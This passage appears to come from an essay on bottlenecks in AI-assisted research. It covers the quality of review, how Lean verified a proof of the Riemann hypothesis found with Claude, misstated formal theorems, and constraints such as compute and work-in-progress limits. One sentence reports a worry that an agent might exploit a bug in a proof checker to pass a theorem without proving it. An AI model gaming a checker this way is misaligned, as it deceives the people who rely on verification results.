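where r is the variance of Δ divided by the variance of T. With agents, the example group can properly check a third of its results. If r is 1, the correlation is 0.83. AI that doubled the number of proper checks would raise it to 0.95. AI that merely predicted human scores would leave q and the correlation unchanged. If authors then learned to write for the AI and r rose to 4, the correlation would fall to 0.60. The model assumes that proper checks are always right, which AI checks are not.

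### What machine-checked proof changes

Formal proof in mathematics is the best answer to the objection. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, usually by computer, against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. The checking program doesn't have to judge whether an argument is convincing, and its result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof.

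On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines long and would take more than two years to read at one line a second for 40 hours a week. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct.

The certification had four parts. Mathlib already contained the statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Several independent programs checked the steps of the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports separate checks, which also found that the proof depends only on Lean's three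 standard axioms.

The checking programs can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 in bugs found in Lean's checkers, after AI had become good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner has not seen one try this without being told to. Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner also wrote one, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. Con-leche was among the programs that checked the Riemann proof. Verifying a checker is feasible here because people can verify it once and then use it on any number of proofs.

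### What people still have to judge about a proof

A person still has to decide whether the formal statement matches the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, but other misstatements are provable, and proving them establishes less than the author intended.

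OpenAI's October collection of mathematical results shows why this check matters. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that this code did, but a reader who knew only that Lean had checked it could easily have assumed that it did.

A statement takes more work to check when it needs more new definitions. The Riemann hypothesis needed none because Mathlib already had them all. A recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in the AI-generated library Tau Ceti. Reading them at one minute a line would take about 93 hours, as long as 47 of the example group's reviews. The Xena post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional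 cases in the classification.

Understanding a proof takes longer still. Within two days of the Riemann proof, Rubinstein had written a 265-page draft guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the argument to 13 hypotheses that it does not prove, and some sections are still unwritten. A shortened version of the formal proof, about 76,000 lines long, followed on 25 November. Mathematicians can already rely on the theorem, but they will need to understand the proof before they can use its ideas elsewhere.

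Machine checking therefore doesn't end the queue for human review. Mathlib had its backlog of 1,171 changes even though Lean checks every submitted proof, because people still have to decide whether the definitions are right and whether the code belongs in a shared library.

### When the constraint moves

Goldratt's last step is to return to the first step once the constraint has moved. If it has moved away from review, the group would notice that the review queue often runs empty and that reviewers have unused hours. The group should also repeat the extra-hour test every few months and after each major change, such as a new model or a new AI reviewer. If more review no longer raises output, the group has to look for the constraint elsewhere.

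Compute is a likely next bottleneck, especially if the group verifies experiments by rerunning them, because a full rerun doubles the processor time for each experiment. If compute is the bottleneck, the log would show both agents and reviewers waiting for processors. The shortage can also be outside the group. Anthropic notes that GitHub, where most software developers keep their code, recorded about a billion code changes in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. GitHub's chief operating officer has said the company is pushing hard to add capacity.

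If the constraint is choosing a direction, accepted results go unused. Suppose the group reaches 60 reviews a week and accepts 24 results, but the people who build on them can use only 12, so the other 12 pile up each week. The group needs better questions or more people to apply the answers.

Repair is harder to recognise as the constraint, because the same reviewers stay just as busy. With the earlier figures, the group would need an AI reviewer to clear 89% of the results to keep up with 60 a week. People would read fewer than seven results a week and spend 27 of their 40 hours on repairs. Halving the error rate would free 13 hours a week, compared with fewer than seven from halving the time per review. The group can see this only if it logs repair and review time separately.

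The constraint can also be a rule that the group made when review was scarce. Suppose the group now has 12 reviewers who could handle 60 results a week, but it still allows only 20 unfinished results at a time. An agent takes a working day to generate each result, and a reviewer who spends two hours a day on review takes another day to review it. Each result is therefore unfinished for at least two days, so by Little's law the group can complete at most 10 reviews a day, or 50 a week. Raising the limit would increase output without adding reviewers.
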